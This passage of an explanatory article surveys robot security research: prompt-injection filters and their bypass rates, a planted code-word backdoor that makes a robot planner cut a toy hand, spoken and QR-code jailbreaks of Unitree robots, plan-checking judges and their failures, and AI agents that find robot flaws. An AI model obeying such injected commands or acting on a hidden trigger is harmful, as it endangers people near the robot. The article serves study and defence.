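Dorzhiev also built a filter for the text and sound routes. Its first stage looks for suspicious words and patterns. It blocks some messages, passes apparently clean ones to the robot's model, and sends doubtful ones to another language model to judge. The filter stopped all the attacks it was designed for. Dorzhiev then wrote 19 disguised versions of them and tried each 30 times. The robot obeyed in 58 of the 570 trials, or 10.2%.

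Two wordings produced all 58 successes, in 60 trials, and the other 17 wordings never worked. An attacker's chance of success therefore depends on the wording, and the overall rate of one in ten doesn't apply to each attempt. An attacker who can experiment in advance can find a wording that works nearly every time, but repeating a poor one is unlikely to help.

The rate also overstates the filter's performance. The filter missed five of the 19 wordings, but the robot's own model did not follow three of those, so only two succeeded. The judge never checked those two because the first stage had passed both as clean.

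Much of the filter's success came from a rule that blocks any message naming both zones. This works well in a test where every legitimate order names one zone, but it would also block an ordinary request to carry a box from one zone to the other. Dorzhiev reports no false alarms on 20 harmless commands, but all 20 told the robot to go to a single zone. An operator should test such a filter on a few weeks of the robot's real orders before relying on it.

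### A code word planted in training

A backdoor needs more preparation than a sign. In *MuTRAP*, Al Nahian, Altaweel and colleagues (2025) planted one in a task planner for household robots. The team presented the work at the robotics conference IROS, and DeGeurin (2026) then reported on it in October in *AI-powered robots can be tricked into slicing off fingers*. When the request contained a code word, a robot arm that should have served an apple put it on a cutting board, picked up a toy knife and cut a toy hand.

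Many robots use a general language model on a central server and adapt it to their work with a soft prompt, a small block of trained numbers that the software places before each task. The attacker either supplies the data for training this block or controls the training. They don't need access to the server's model, and they can't change it or the robot's hardware. Someone must later get the code word into the robot's instructions.

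The training combines two goals:

training error = error on ordinary tasks + error on tasks that contain a code word

In the second part, the harmful plan is the "correct" answer. Minimising the sum produces a planner that behaves normally until the code word appears. Across seven language models, the code words triggered the harmful plan in 97% to 100% of tests, and the planner gave safe answers to at least 99% of ordinary requests.

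Success on ordinary household tasks in a simulator also stayed about the same on average, but success on some tasks changed a lot. With the Llama 2 model, success at working on a computer fell from 97% to 62%, while success at watching television rose from 5% to 51%. A buyer with results from a clean version could notice such changes, but retraining for innocent reasons can also cause them.

The attack can use up to 20 code words, which makes it harder to detect because some detection methods look for a single word with an unusually strong effect on the output. But using several words can also make the planner too sensitive. When the researchers chose ten words by older rules of thumb, unrelated words set off the harmful plan up to 72% of the time. Choosing the words by optimisation reduced this to 2.5%, and to 1.6% with 20 words.

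Even 1.6% leaves a tester something to find. If each unrelated word had an independent 1.6% chance of setting off the backdoor, then trying 100 of them would reveal it at least once with a probability of about 80%:

1 − 0.984¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.80

The true chance could be much lower if only a few particular words cause the false triggers. But the test is easy to run, because the tester needs only the planner's written output and can leave the arm switched off.

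### Why VLAs are harder to check

The compromised planner wrote its plan as a list of steps, and the last step explicitly mentioned cutting a hand, so any check between the planner and the arm could have rejected the plan. A VLA doesn't write such a list, so a monitor would have much less to inspect if a VLA had the same backdoor.

Researchers have attacked VLAs by adding text to the instruction or a patterned patch to the scene. Al Nahian and colleagues note that such additions often work for only one instruction, so an attacker has to compute new ones for each instruction. The toy-knife demonstration used a language-model planner, so it is not evidence that a backdoor would work in a VLA on a real robot.

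Measuring the effect of an attack on a VLA also requires knowing how often the model fails without one. Four of the models in *ROBOSHACKLES* failed in every scene even without an attacker, so an attack couldn't raise their failure rate. A tester therefore needs a measure that distinguishes a small twitch from a reach towards someone's hand.

### What a staged demonstration can show

Qu, Xu and Xiao of the security team DARKNAVY presented *Skynet Starter Kit* at a hacker conference in December 2025. According to the talk's abstract, a single spoken or typed sentence jailbroke the AI agent on a Unitree humanoid and let them run their own code with root access. They also combined this with their cloud takeover. Root access in the attacks on Unitree's Bluetooth link came from flaws in conventional software, but here the attackers got in through the AI agent, so an agent's permissions also belong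 on the list of things to inspect.

A team called BT6 gave another demonstration at the Black Hat conference in August 2026, using a Unitree Go2 with Google's Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 and 2.0 models. Antipov (2026) reports in *Взлом? Не, просто поговорили — и робопес Unitree напал на человека* that the attackers used only the robot dog's camera and microphone. Phrases spoken nearby could make it behave more aggressively. The attackers also used a QR code to instruct it to find a person wearing shoes of a certain colour, run up and jump.

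BT6 sorted the results into three classes. In the first, an outsider's instruction makes the robot move against its task or its safety rules. In the second, the attacker's text effectively replaces the operator as the source of commands. In the third, the robot ignores, delays or reinterprets later commands because of something it took in earlier. The third class is a particular concern if operators rely on a spoken "stop", because that command passes through the same model that the attacker has already influenced. This is another reason to give the emergency stop its own route to the motors.

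Even in a staged demonstration, one success is enough to prove that an input can trigger a movement. BT6 also compared the robot dog's behaviour before, during and after the signal, which makes it less likely that the dog would have jumped without it.

BT6's demonstration can't show how often the attack works, because the audience sees only the attempts that the presenters chose. The Go2 that Robey and colleagues attacked in 2024 used a different company's model, so BT6's result may partly reflect how the presenters gave the Gemini models control of the dog and which skills the models could call. The most useful follow-up would be to count attempts and successes on a robot in its factory configuration, with several voices, distances and lighting conditions.

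### Judges and written rules

One alternative to filtering the input is to check the plan the model produces. An advantage is that a plan to cut a person's hand is just as recognisable whether it came from a jailbreak, a misleading sign or a backdoor.

RoboGuard, a guardrail for robots that use language models, has two stages. In the first, a trusted language model writes safety rules for the robot's current surroundings, and the second enforces those rules on every plan. *Safe Task Completion via Graph-Based Planning for LLM-Powered Robots* (2026) compares several defences and traces every harmful plan that got past RoboGuard to a mistake in the rules, not in their enforcement. Dorzhiev's two-stage filter failed in a similar way, because an error in its first stage left the second with nothing to correct.

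In the same comparison, every defence scored above 80% on RoboGuard's own set of test instructions. None of those instructions contained a legitimate task, so refusing all of them was correct. A robot that refuses everything is useless, so a fair test also has to include ordinary requests and requests that mix a legitimate task with a harmful one.

### When each movement is harmless

Hard limits on speed and force don't depend on any language model. A separate controller caps how fast the arm moves and stops it when it meets unexpected resistance, whatever the model has requested. Speed limits are effective because the energy of a moving part grows with the square of its speed:

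energy = ½ × mass × speed²

An arm with a moving mass of 4 kilograms carries 2 joules of kinetic energy at 1 metre per second, but only 0.125 joules at a quarter of that speed. However, the speed limit has to be one that the model cannot change. Antipov reports that the Go2's firmware includes a command that switches off obstacle avoidance, and that BT6 found combinations of assigned roles that could disable object detection. If the model can issue such a command, an attacker who controls the model can remove the protection first.

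Limits on speed and force also don't guard against harm that doesn't come from impact. A knife can cut at low speed and with little force. *PROTEA* (Altaweel, Al Nahian and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that pours bleach into a cup, moves the cup to a table and later uses it to serve coffee. Each action is ordinary and involves no dangerous movement, and other chores may come between them. Recognising the danger requires remembering what was in the cup.

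To test whether language models can detect such plans, the team inserted harmful behaviour into ordinary household plans. In the easy cases the harmful steps came together, and in the hard ones at least five harmless steps separated them. A language model then read the whole plan and judged whether it was harmful. Grok 3 mini caught 96% of the harmful plans, but Phi-4 only 51%. The weaker models did worst when the harmful steps were far apart.

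PROTEA removes irrelevant objects from the scene description, then judges one step at a time while keeping a record of what has changed, such as what is in each cup. This helped the weaker judges considerably but mostly added false alarms for the stronger ones. With Grok 3 mini, the share of alarms that were correct fell from 93% to 69%, while the share of harmful plans it caught hardly changed. The stricter judges flagged a robot for walking towards a bin or throwing away clean towels.

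False alarms are a safety problem as well as a nuisance. If a judge wrongly stops 5% of harmless plans and a household robot makes 40 harmless plans a day, the owner has to override the judge twice a day and may soon do so without looking. The judge also relies on an accurate record of the scene, so an attacker who can make the camera misread the bleach bottle's label can mislead both the judge and the planner.

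Some attacks use only safe actions, so a judge that looks for harm will miss them. *AuthGuard-R* (2026) describes hijacking a robot's mission with orders that break no safety rule. For example, a delivery robot can bring a parcel to the wrong person while moving gently, avoiding every obstacle and endangering nobody. To prevent this, the robot has to check whether the person giving the order has the authority to change the destination, as well as whether the action is safe. AuthGuard-R rejected every unauthorised action in its live experiments, but those were small, and it has not yet been tested at full scale or with a simulated robot.

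## Using AI agents to find the flaws

Testers can also use language models to look for flaws in robots. An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, so it can read files, scan networks and run programs. It tests a robot in a loop:

1. Read the code, or probe the robot's interfaces to see what responds.
2. Form a hypothesis, such as "this service will accept a command without a password".
3. Write a test that would show whether the hypothesis is right.
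4. Run the test on the robot or in a simulator.
5. Read the result, then refine the hypothesis or try another.

A fuzzer also runs tests and checks the results, but it usually just varies the same kinds of input. An agent can use one result to design a different kind of test. For instance, if it finds a password in a settings file, it can work out which server the password belongs to and try to log in.

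Researchers have given agents two main tasks. One is inspecting a finished product for ways an attacker could get in, the kind of work that took Laflamme about three months on the Unitree G1. The other is searching source code for logic flaws, in which the software breaks a rule it should follow, often without crashing. Inspection results are usually easier to check, because a tester can see whether the robot obeys a stranger's command. To confirm a logic flaw, the tester also has to establish what the robot should have done.

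### A lawnmower, an exoskeleton and a window cleaner

In the best-known inspection study, a joint project of Alias Robotics and IOActive published in March 2026, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues ran black-box tests on three consumer robots. They used CAI (Cybersecurity AI), an open-source agent made by Alias Robotics. Starting from only the product's name, the agent looked for network and wireless interfaces, tested them for weaknesses, and wrote and tried attacks where feasible. A human operator guided it throughout.

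The agent used three flaws to get from one Hookii lawnmower to the 267 mowers on the maker's server. A debugging service gave it root access to the mower without a password, the server login stored on the mower was the same across the fleet, and the server's management page still accepted the factory-default administrator login. IOActive estimates that a team would have needed days to map such a chain of flaws in 2017.

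The researchers rated the flaws themselves, using CVSS:

| Robot | Critical | High | Medium | Low | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hookii lawnmower | 4 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 9 |
| Hypershell exoskeleton | 9 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 12 |
| HOBOT window cleaner | 3 | 7 | 5 | 2 | 17 |
| All three | 16 | 14 | 6 | 2 | 38 |

The total somewhat overstates the number of separate problems. Two of the lawnmower's flaws involve the same unencrypted connection, and two of the exoskeleton's arise because it doesn't check who is sending commands over BLE. Two of the window cleaner's entries rated "high" concern data protection and have no CVSS score.

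The evidence for individual flaws also varies in strength. The researchers confirmed that 16 BLE commands, including motor control, worked on the window cleaner without a login. But they found two of the exoskeleton's flaws only by reading code from its phone app and never triggered them on the device. One of these may be among the most dangerous in the study, because it might invert a setting for motors strapped to the wearer's legs. The researchers also inferred that the window cleaner's debugging port was unlocked, because that is the chip's usual default, but they didn't check the port. Another flaw, a leak of data about a different company's air conditioner, appeared only once.

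### How much time the agent saved

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues report that the agent needed about 7 hours in total for the three robots, while human experts would need an estimated 33 hours, about 4.7 times as long. They put the speedup at three to five times across the robots. Running three agents at once could reduce the time to about three hours.

These were not controlled measurements. The agent's times are approximate, cover only active analysis and stop once it had validated most of the flaws. An independent team inspected the exoskeleton without the agent and got similar results in about five hours. The study says that finding the 38 flaws would previously have taken "months of specialized security research", which is hard to reconcile with either the 5 hours or the 33. A saving of a few hours per robot is plausible, but the evidence doesn't support a reduction from months to hours.

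Both firms have a commercial interest in the result. Alias Robotics makes the agent and a defensive product for robots, and the study calls for AI-based successors to that product. IOActive ends its account by offering its testing services. These interests are a reason to want an independent comparison of the times, but not to doubt that the window cleaner accepted commands from strangers, which anyone with the same model can check. In a fair comparison, several teams would get the same robot and the same number of hours, and only half would use the agent.

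The study also says that anyone with access to such tools can now hack robots. It provides little evidence for this, because specialists guided the agent, including Laflamme and Lucas Apa, who co-wrote the 2017 survey of robot flaws. No beginner tried the same task, and the study doesn't separate the agent's contribution from the specialists'.

### An owner who reached thousands of vacuums

A case from February 2026 is better evidence on that question. Malwarebytes' *Hobby coder accidentally creates vacuum robot army* (2026) describes how Sammy Azdoufal wanted to steer a new DJI Romo robot vacuum with a PlayStation controller. Azdoufal used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, to decompile DJI's phone app, work out how the vacuum communicated, extract its access token and build a replacement app. When the new app connected to DJI's server, about 7,000 vacuums in 24 countries responded.

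Azdoufal could watch through the vacuums' cameras, listen through their microphones and produce floor plans of their owners' homes. The server checked that a program had a valid token but not which vacuums the token belonged to, much as Unitree's cloud service released robots' keys to people who didn't own the robots. DJI said it had always encrypted the connection. Encryption stops outsiders from reading traffic in transit, but the server itself was giving other owners' data to a logged-in customer. DJI released two patches, on 8 and 10 February.

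Azdoufal wasn't looking for a flaw and apparently needed no background in robot security. But *One man accidentally gained access to thousands of robot vacuums* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes him as a software engineer, so the case doesn't show what someone who can't program could do. Neither account describes him driving anyone else's vacuum, so the case is stronger evidence of a privacy failure than of a physical danger.

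### How Impossible Mission Finder works

A logic flaw in an autopilot is harder to find than a missing password, because the mistake may lie in how two distant parts of the code interact. *Mission (Im)Possible* (Liang, Li and colleagues, October 2026) presents Impossible Mission Finder (IMF), which divides the search for such flaws in PX4 and ArduPilot among three agents.

The auditor proposes flaws. Before it starts, conventional code-analysis software traces each MAVLink command through the autopilot and saves the code that the command affects, which the researchers call a slice. The auditor can request the slice for one command, or the places where two commands affect the same value, and it can open other files if it needs more detail.

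The tester turns each hypothesis into a short program that performs an operator's actions, such as uploading a mission or setting a no-fly zone. A language model checks that the program tests the hypothesis, then IMF runs it in software-in-the-loop simulation. In a sample of 50 hypotheses, the tester produced a valid test on the first attempt for 36 and within three attempts for 46.

The log analyser checks whether the predicted failure happened. A few seconds of simulated flight can produce thousands of nearly identical log entries, so the analyser keeps a running summary of the drone's state and calls its language model only after at least ten relevant changes. This cut calls to the model by 97%.

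### A drone that never reaches its waypoint

One flaw involved PX4's home position, the point from which the drone measures the altitudes in its mission:

target altitude = home altitude + waypoint height

Suppose home is 100 metres above sea level and the next waypoint is 50 metres above home, so the drone flies towards an altitude of 150 metres. On the way, the operator changes the home altitude to 120 metres. The part of PX4 that checks whether the drone has arrived now uses a target of 170 metres, while the part that steers the drone still uses 150.

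The drone gets to 150 metres and fails the check because it is 20 metres too low. PX4 normally recalculates the steering target when the mission changes or the drone reaches a waypoint. Neither happens, so the drone can circle the waypoint indefinitely. No program crashes, and the drone stays stable. PGFuzz could catch this only if someone had already written a rule that covers it.

Another flaw was that when an operator paused a mission, PX4 could switch to hold mode while the navigation software kept the old target, so the drone flew on towards the next waypoint. An operator who paused the flight to avoid an obstacle would see hold mode on the screen while the drone kept approaching the obstacle. In a third case, PX4 accepted a new no-fly zone but did not reliably recheck the mission it had already loaded, so the drone could fly into the zone.

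### From 428 hypotheses to 105 flaws

| Stage | Number left | What was removed |
|---|---|---|
| Auditor proposes flaws | 428 | |
| IMF checks what simulation can test | 193 | 235 that depended on hardware such as cameras, gimbals and winches |
| Log analyser reports likely flaws | 147 | 46 that it judged to be false alarms |
| Two experts review the reports | 107 | 40 more false alarms |
| Researchers merge duplicates | 105 | 2 repeated findings |

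Testing confirmed about a quarter of the 428 original hypotheses as flaws, but 235 were never tested. If the untested hypotheses were correct as often as the tested ones, they would include about 130 more flaws. The true number could be very different, because code that controls a winch may have different problems from code that follows a route. A tester with the right hardware could check many of the untested hypotheses on a bench.

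Of the 193 reports that were tested, 107 (about 55%) proved correct. Expert review was essential because 40 of the 147 reports that reached the experts were wrong. Sometimes the auditor misinterpreted a command and treated a valid special value as an error. In other cases it missed a safeguard elsewhere in the code or combined conditions that could never occur together. The analyser also classified some normal delays as permanent failures.

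Some of the 105 flaws are less subtle than the circling drone. In 57 of them, the autopilot handled a command's input badly, for example by accepting a negative radius for a no-fly zone. Such flaws resemble the missing range checks that fuzzers had already found in large numbers. Another 29 came from parts of the software using inconsistent information, as with the home altitude. In 11, the autopilot did not follow the MAVLink specification, and in 8 it failed to enforce a safeguard.

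"Confirmed" here means that the two experts agreed, not that the autopilots' developers accepted the flaws or that anyone reproduced them on a physical drone. Many of the flaws require an operator's access, so not all of them are vulnerabilities.

### The hypothesis as a test oracle

The drone fuzzers each applied one set of rules to every flight. IMF uses a different test oracle for each test, because the auditor's hypothesis includes a prediction that the analyser can check without a general definition of unsafe flight. For the home-altitude flaw, the analyser checks whether the drone stays near the waypoint without moving on to the next one.

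To measure how much this helps, Liang and colleagues prepared 50 flight logs, 25 with a confirmed flaw and 25 without. They compared the analyser with a version that did not receive the hypothesis, and with Dronlomaly, an older program that learns to recognise unusual movement. They scored each method with F1, which combines missed flaws and false alarms in one number:

F1 = 2 × flaws found / (2 × flaws found + false alarms + flaws missed)

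| Method | Flaws found | False alarms | Flaws missed | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analyser with the hypothesis | 19 | 3 | 6 | 0.81 |
| Analyser without the hypothesis | 18 | 11 | 7 | 0.67 |
| Dronlomaly | 4 | 15 | 21 | 0.18 |

The full analyser's score is 38 / (38 + 3 + 6), or 0.81. The hypothesis helped it find only one more flaw but reduced the false alarms from 11 to 3. The score of 0.67 is less impressive than it looks, because a program that called every log faulty would get the same score by finding all 25 flaws and raising 25 false alarms.

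Dronlomaly did badly because it monitors speed and acceleration, and a drone with a logic flaw may move normally. The researchers used its default settings and didn't adapt it to these flaws, so the comparison shows only that it is poorly suited to finding them. It may still be useful for detecting a damaged motor.

The 25 faulty logs came from flaws that IMF had already reported and the experts had confirmed. The analyser therefore missed six flaws of a kind it had caught before, which suggests that its verdicts can vary between runs. It might do worse on flaws it has never caught, and some of the 46 hypotheses it rejected may have been correct.

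Relying on the hypothesis can also cause false positives. If the auditor misunderstands what a command should do, the drone may behave as predicted while working correctly, and the analyser will report a flaw. Using a model instead of PGFuzz's handwritten policies saves the hours spent writing them, but someone still has to check that the model's rules are correct.

### Whole files and selected code

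Before building IMF, Liang and colleagues tested whether language models could find the home-altitude flaw. They gave four models either a hand-picked excerpt of the relevant code or the complete source files for navigation and missions, and ran each combination three times. GPT-5.4 found the flaw in all three runs with the excerpt, while the smaller models sometimes noticed part of it. None of the models found it when given the complete files, and they instead reported simpler problems, such as numbers too large for the variables that hold them.

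The researchers attribute this to models favouring the kinds of flaws common in their training data. Recognising this flaw also requires connecting two calculations that use the same altitude but run at different times. In a whole file, unrelated code makes that connection hard to see. In PX4, the connection may not appear as a direct call, because the programs pass values through middleware. IMF's code analysis follows each value from the program that publishes it to the programs that use it.

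A hand-picked slice gives the model a big hint, because whoever picks it already knows where the flaw is. A fairer test compared the auditor with and without its database of automatically generated slices. On PX4, it flagged 28 possible flaws with the database and 17 without. On ArduPilot, where programs more often call one another directly, it flagged 23 and 22. The smaller difference on ArduPilot fits the explanation, but the test counted possible flaws, not confirmed ones, so some of the extra ones on PX4 may have been wrong.

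### What newer models can do

IMF used GPT-5.4 for its auditor and tester, and newer models are better at finding logic flaws in ordinary software. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026), published on 2 December, compared four ways of using language models to find such flaws. Pogorelec (2026) gives the details in *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws*. The researchers used 21 known bugs from four open-source programs: a database, an image library and two compression tools. They gave Claude Mythos 5 the code from before each repair. A bug counted as found if the model produced an input that gave different results in the old and repaired versions.

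In one round the model had only the code. In the other, the researchers also told it which rule the software was supposed to follow:

| Method | Bugs found from code alone | Bugs found when told the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Agent reads and tests the code | 11 | 20 |
| Model tries to prove the code correct | 8 | 21 |
| Model guides symbolic execution, which works out the inputs that lead to each path | 0 | 13 |
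| Model helps a fuzzer | 0 | 1 |

The simplest method did best without the rule. Even the count of 13 for symbolic execution overstates what that method contributed, because the model spotted those bugs while reading the code and the symbolic-execution software confirmed only two of them. Drone fuzzers such as PGFuzz are still useful despite the fuzzing result, because their test oracles are designed for flight and these 21 bugs have nothing to do with robots.

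Progress between models was rapid. Working from code alone, Claude Sonnet 4.5 found one of the 21 bugs, Claude Opus 4.5 found five and Claude Mythos 5.2 found 15. Antipov (2026), in *Linux, к твоему контролёру есть вопросы*, adds that Claude Opus 5.5 found 13. He notes that the set is small and that newer models remember some of the old bugs from training, which may account for part of the improvement. But the same project also found previously unknown bugs, which the models could not have remembered, including more than a hundred in a part of the Linux kernel that checks small programs before running them.

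These results suggest a current model may need less help than GPT-5.4 did. But the four programs are much smaller and more self-contained than an autopilot with millions of lines of code, and their correct output doesn't depend on wind or momentum. Running IMF with a newer model, with and without its slices, would show whether selecting the code still matters.

### Whether attackers or makers gain more

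Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues argue that AI has helped attackers far more than defenders, because an agent now supplies much of the specialist knowledge an attack used to require. An attacker also needs only one usable flaw, while the maker has to deal with all of them.

The opposing argument is that makers can run the same agents first. They have the source code and can test a prototype before any attacker can buy the product. They also know what the software is supposed to do, which seems a large advantage. Telling Claude Mythos 5 the rule the software was supposed to follow raised the number of bugs found from 11 to 20 with one method and from 8 to 21 with another.

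That comparison probably exaggerates the makers' advantage, because the researchers supplied the exact rule that each bug broke. A maker may have thousands of rules, many of them unwritten, and doesn't know which one its software breaks. Inside knowledge hardly matters for finding the flaws in the consumer robots, because anyone can guess that a stranger shouldn't be able to switch off a window-cleaning robot's pump or look through the camera on someone else's vacuum. Makers of open-source autopilots have no advantage in access either, since attackers can read the same code.

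In *Even superintelligent AI can’t just fix all the security bugs*, Saxe (2026) argues more broadly that no specification fully captures what people want from a program, and that modern systems are spread across organisations that don't share their code. For example, the HOBOT window cleaner's app connects to a cloud platform run by another company, Gizwits. HOBOT could examine every line of its own software and still miss a flaw in that platform.

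Finding flaws helps a defender only if someone fixes them. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* reports that Anthropic's model flagged 23,019 possible vulnerabilities in 281 open-source projects. Outside firms had reviewed 1,900 of these by 22 May 2026, and about 91% of those were real, though the sample may have favoured the strongest candidates. Maintainers had received 1,596 reports, but the projects had incorporated only 97 fixes. In *Myths in R2Land*, pancake (2026) describes receiving 372 well-documented reports about a program that one person maintains as a hobby.

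Larger organisations can do much better. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in a single version of the Firefox browser, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic warns Claude Mythos Preview finds bugs faster than developers can patch*. The work took more than 100 developers about two months, according to pancake. A robot maker with a small software team can run the agent for seven hours far more easily than it can do that much repair work.

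Repairs can also be slow to reach machines already in use. Anthropic's *Finding and fixing an 18-year-old vulnerability in server firmware* (2026) warns that the fix for a flaw in widely used start-up software could take months to reach deployed servers. Robots may have the same problem when a flaw is in their firmware, although a maker can fix a flaw in its cloud service for the whole fleet at once. In the new database of robot flaws, Modern Robotics & A.I. reports confirmed evidence of a fix for 127 of the 255 robot records, or about 50%, compared with 90% for AI software. The true share for robots could be higher, because some makers may have repaired flaws without announcing it.

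Attackers probably have the advantage for now with robots already in people's homes, especially where the maker ignores reports or can't easily update the machines. Makers have a much better chance with products they haven't sold yet. CAI is open source, and it didn't need source code to find the window cleaner's worst flaws, so HOBOT could have run the same inspection on a prototype and added authentication before the robot went on sale.

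## Confirming that a failure is real and estimating how often it happens

A window-cleaning robot that accepts commands from strangers will accept them every time, so one demonstration is enough to confirm the failure. But many failures in moving machines are intermittent. A drone may ignore its pilot on one take-off and respond normally on the next, even though the tester repeated every step. The tester must then find out what differed, whether the failure also happens on the physical machine, and how often to expect it.

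### Why a failure seen once may not return

Timing is a common reason that a failure appears in one run and not in another. Chur and colleagues explain that a robot's programs run side by side and update at different rates, which complicates the exchange of messages between them. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (Valle, Ali and Arrieta, 2026) describes the effect on the Leo Rover, a small wheeled robot that steers round a track with a neural network. If the computer is busy, the network takes slightly longer to process a camera image. The rover then takes its next picture from a slightly different place and steers a little differently, and the difference can grow until the rover leaves the track.

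Some AI models are random by design. Valle and colleagues also tested a robot arm controlled by GR00T N1.7, a VLA from NVIDIA. The model turns random numbers into movements, so the arm may grasp an object in one run and miss it in the next, even with the same instruction and starting position. Switching the randomness off doesn't always make results repeatable. Dorzhiev set the language models to always choose the most likely answer, but some still varied between identical trials, apparently because of how the hosting companies run them.

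On a physical robot, even more conditions change between runs. The battery drains, bearings wear, sensors warm up, the light shifts, and noise makes every sensor reading slightly different.

The log may also omit the variable that explains the failure. *Using Causal Inference to Test Systems with Hidden and Interacting Variables* (2025) points out that the driving simulator CARLA doesn't record how many of the requested pedestrians and vehicles it actually placed in the scene. A tester who asks for 50 pedestrians might get 43 in one run and 50 in the next. If the car crashes in only one of those runs, the log won't show that the number of pedestrians differed. The Mars helicopter Ingenuity would likewise have appeared to swing for no reason if its pictures and their timestamps had not been recorded.

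### How often repeated simulations disagree

Programmers call a test flaky if its result changes between identical runs. Estimates of how many simulated driving tests are flaky vary widely. *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022) reports 1% to 5%, depending on the definition of a failure. *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (Amini, Naseri and Nejati, 2023) reports much higher rates using two open-source simulators. It distinguishes soft flakiness, in which the measurements vary, from hard flakiness, in which the verdict switches between pass and fail. Valle and colleagues summarise these results as 4% to 68% for soft flakiness and up to 74% for hard flakiness in some configurations.

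A more recent study, *Empirically evaluating flaky tests for autonomous driving systems in simulated environments* (Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin, 2025), found that about a third of driving scenarios in CARLA were potentially flaky because of bugs in the simulator and its rendering software, according to *Detecting and Mitigating Flakiness in REST API Fuzzing* (2026).

These figures depend partly on how many times the researchers repeated each test. If a test fails in 10% of runs, two runs will disagree only 18% of the time:

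2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18

With ten runs, the chance of seeing both results rises to about 65%:

1 − 0.9¹⁰ − 0.1¹⁰ ≈ 0.65

A low flakiness rate based on two or three repeats may therefore just mean that the researchers stopped early.

Flakiness also distorts automated searches. A search that runs each scene once may discard a dangerous one because the car happened to get through, or spend hours refining a scene that failed by chance. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) runs each test in two simulators and prioritizes results on which they agree. This should filter out faults peculiar to one simulator, but both can be wrong in the same way if, for example, neither models glare from a low sun.

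### Reproducing a failure step by step

A sensible order of work starts with the cheapest and most repeatable methods:

1. Save the logs, settings and software versions from the original run.
2. Replay the recorded messages into the program that seems to be at fault.
3. Rerun the whole test in simulation, keeping everything fixed that can be fixed.
4. Cut the test down to the part that causes the failure.
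5. Repeat it with the robot's real electronics connected to a simulated body and world, which engineers call hardware-in-the-loop simulation.
6. Repeat it on the complete machine, in the least dangerous setting that will work.

Replaying recorded messages removes most of the variation, because the program receives the same inputs each time. In *DeFT*, Huai, Chen and colleagues (2026) recorded the messages between the programs of a self-driving system during simulated drives, then fed them to the planning program alone. The replays consistently detected the same 658 collision failures as the full simulations and cut the time needed to reproduce them by 44% to 78%.

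A replay is better for locating a fault than for checking a repair. If a developer changes the planner so that the car brakes earlier, the recorded messages still show what happened without the earlier braking. A replay can also hide a failure caused by late or reordered messages if it delivers them on time and in order.

For the full rerun, the tester has to restore more than the robot's position. Chur and colleagues list the robot's estimate of its position, its map, its configuration and the test environment among a test's starting conditions. A robot that starts in the right place but with a different estimate of its position may immediately behave differently.

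Tests also have to use the right version of the software. Dorzhiev first measured attacks against a simplified copy of the robot's message filter, and 52.6% got through. When the attacks were run against the filter the robot actually used, 10.2% got through.

To shorten the test, Valle and colleagues adapted delta debugging, which removes part of a failing input, reruns the test and keeps the shorter version if the failure remains. In their example, a rover follows a circuit recorded as 20 points and leaves the track at point 17. The software discards the last three points because they come after the failure. It then starts the rover at point 9, roughly halfway, and the rover still leaves the track. Starting at point 13 also reproduces the failure, but starting at point 15 doesn't. The software goes back to point 14, where the failure occurs again, so the tester has four points to study instead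 of 20.

One run per step isn't enough when the failure is intermittent. If the shorter version fails 60% of the time, a single run has a 40% chance of passing, which would lead the software to wrongly classify the part it removed as essential. Valle and colleagues therefore confirm shortened versions with 30 runs. They also check that the rover fails in the same way as before, since leaving the track at a different bend may have a different cause.

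Shortening the test generally made the failure more repeatable, probably because random differences had less time to build up. With the faster version of the method, the shortened tests typically reproduced the failure every time on two of the three Leo Rover circuits and more than 80% of the time on the third.

On one circuit, tests shortened with 10 runs per check reproduced the failure 56% of the time on average, compared with 100% for those shortened with 30. Using 40 runs raised the average computing time from about 3.3 hours to 12 hours without improving the result.

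Hardware-in-the-loop simulation adds the real processor, with its limited memory and real delays. The sensors still receive artificial data and nothing vibrates, so a failure that depends on a shaking camera won't appear until the physical robot moves.

### Failures that exist on only one side of the gap

The sim-to-real gap can produce false alarms as well as missed failures. Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, found both with a small camera-and-lidar car on indoor tracks. They compared simulation, real driving and two methods that combine them. In vehicle-in-the-loop testing, the real car drives while its software receives simulated sensor data. In mixed reality, the software receives real sensor data with virtual objects added.

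They tested an end-to-end model that steers from camera images, and a modular system that detects obstacles with lidar and plans a path around them. The table shows the courses on which simulation and reality disagreed, with the number of failed runs:

| Software and course | Simulation | Vehicle-in-the-loop | Mixed reality | Real car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End-to-end, obstacle on a bend | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
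| Modular, obstacle on a bend | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| End-to-end, unfamiliar room | 0 of 3 | not tested | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

The first row shows a false alarm. The end-to-end model was trained on real camera images, and it drove off the simulated track every time but never off the real one. The other two rows show missed failures. In the unfamiliar room, the real surroundings probably caused errors that the simulator's simpler images did not.

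Chance is an unlikely explanation, even with so few runs. If the modular system were equally likely to fail in simulation and in reality, four failures in 16 runs would all occur on the real car only about 4% of the time. The equivalent figure for the false alarm is 0.4%.

To find the cause of the modular system's failures, Lambertenghi and colleagues gave its planner the obstacles' true positions instead of the lidar's estimates. The real car then completed all eight runs, so the failures came from obstacle detection. They had not appeared in simulation because the simulated lidar data was too clean.

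The simulator also modelled the car's movement inaccurately. On left turns, the real car had a turning radius of about 1.8 metres, compared with about 1 metre in simulation. Right turns matched much better, possibly because the researchers had calibrated the model on them. But when the planner had the true obstacle positions, the simulated and real paths nearly matched, so on this course the sensor data contributed more to the mismatch than the steering error did.

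Mixed reality matched the real failure counts in every case, although some of the modular system's failures happened at slightly different places. The method still needs a real car and a real track, so it can't replace simulation for running thousands of tests. It's most useful for checking cases selected through simulation, particularly when a crash with a physical obstacle would be dangerous.

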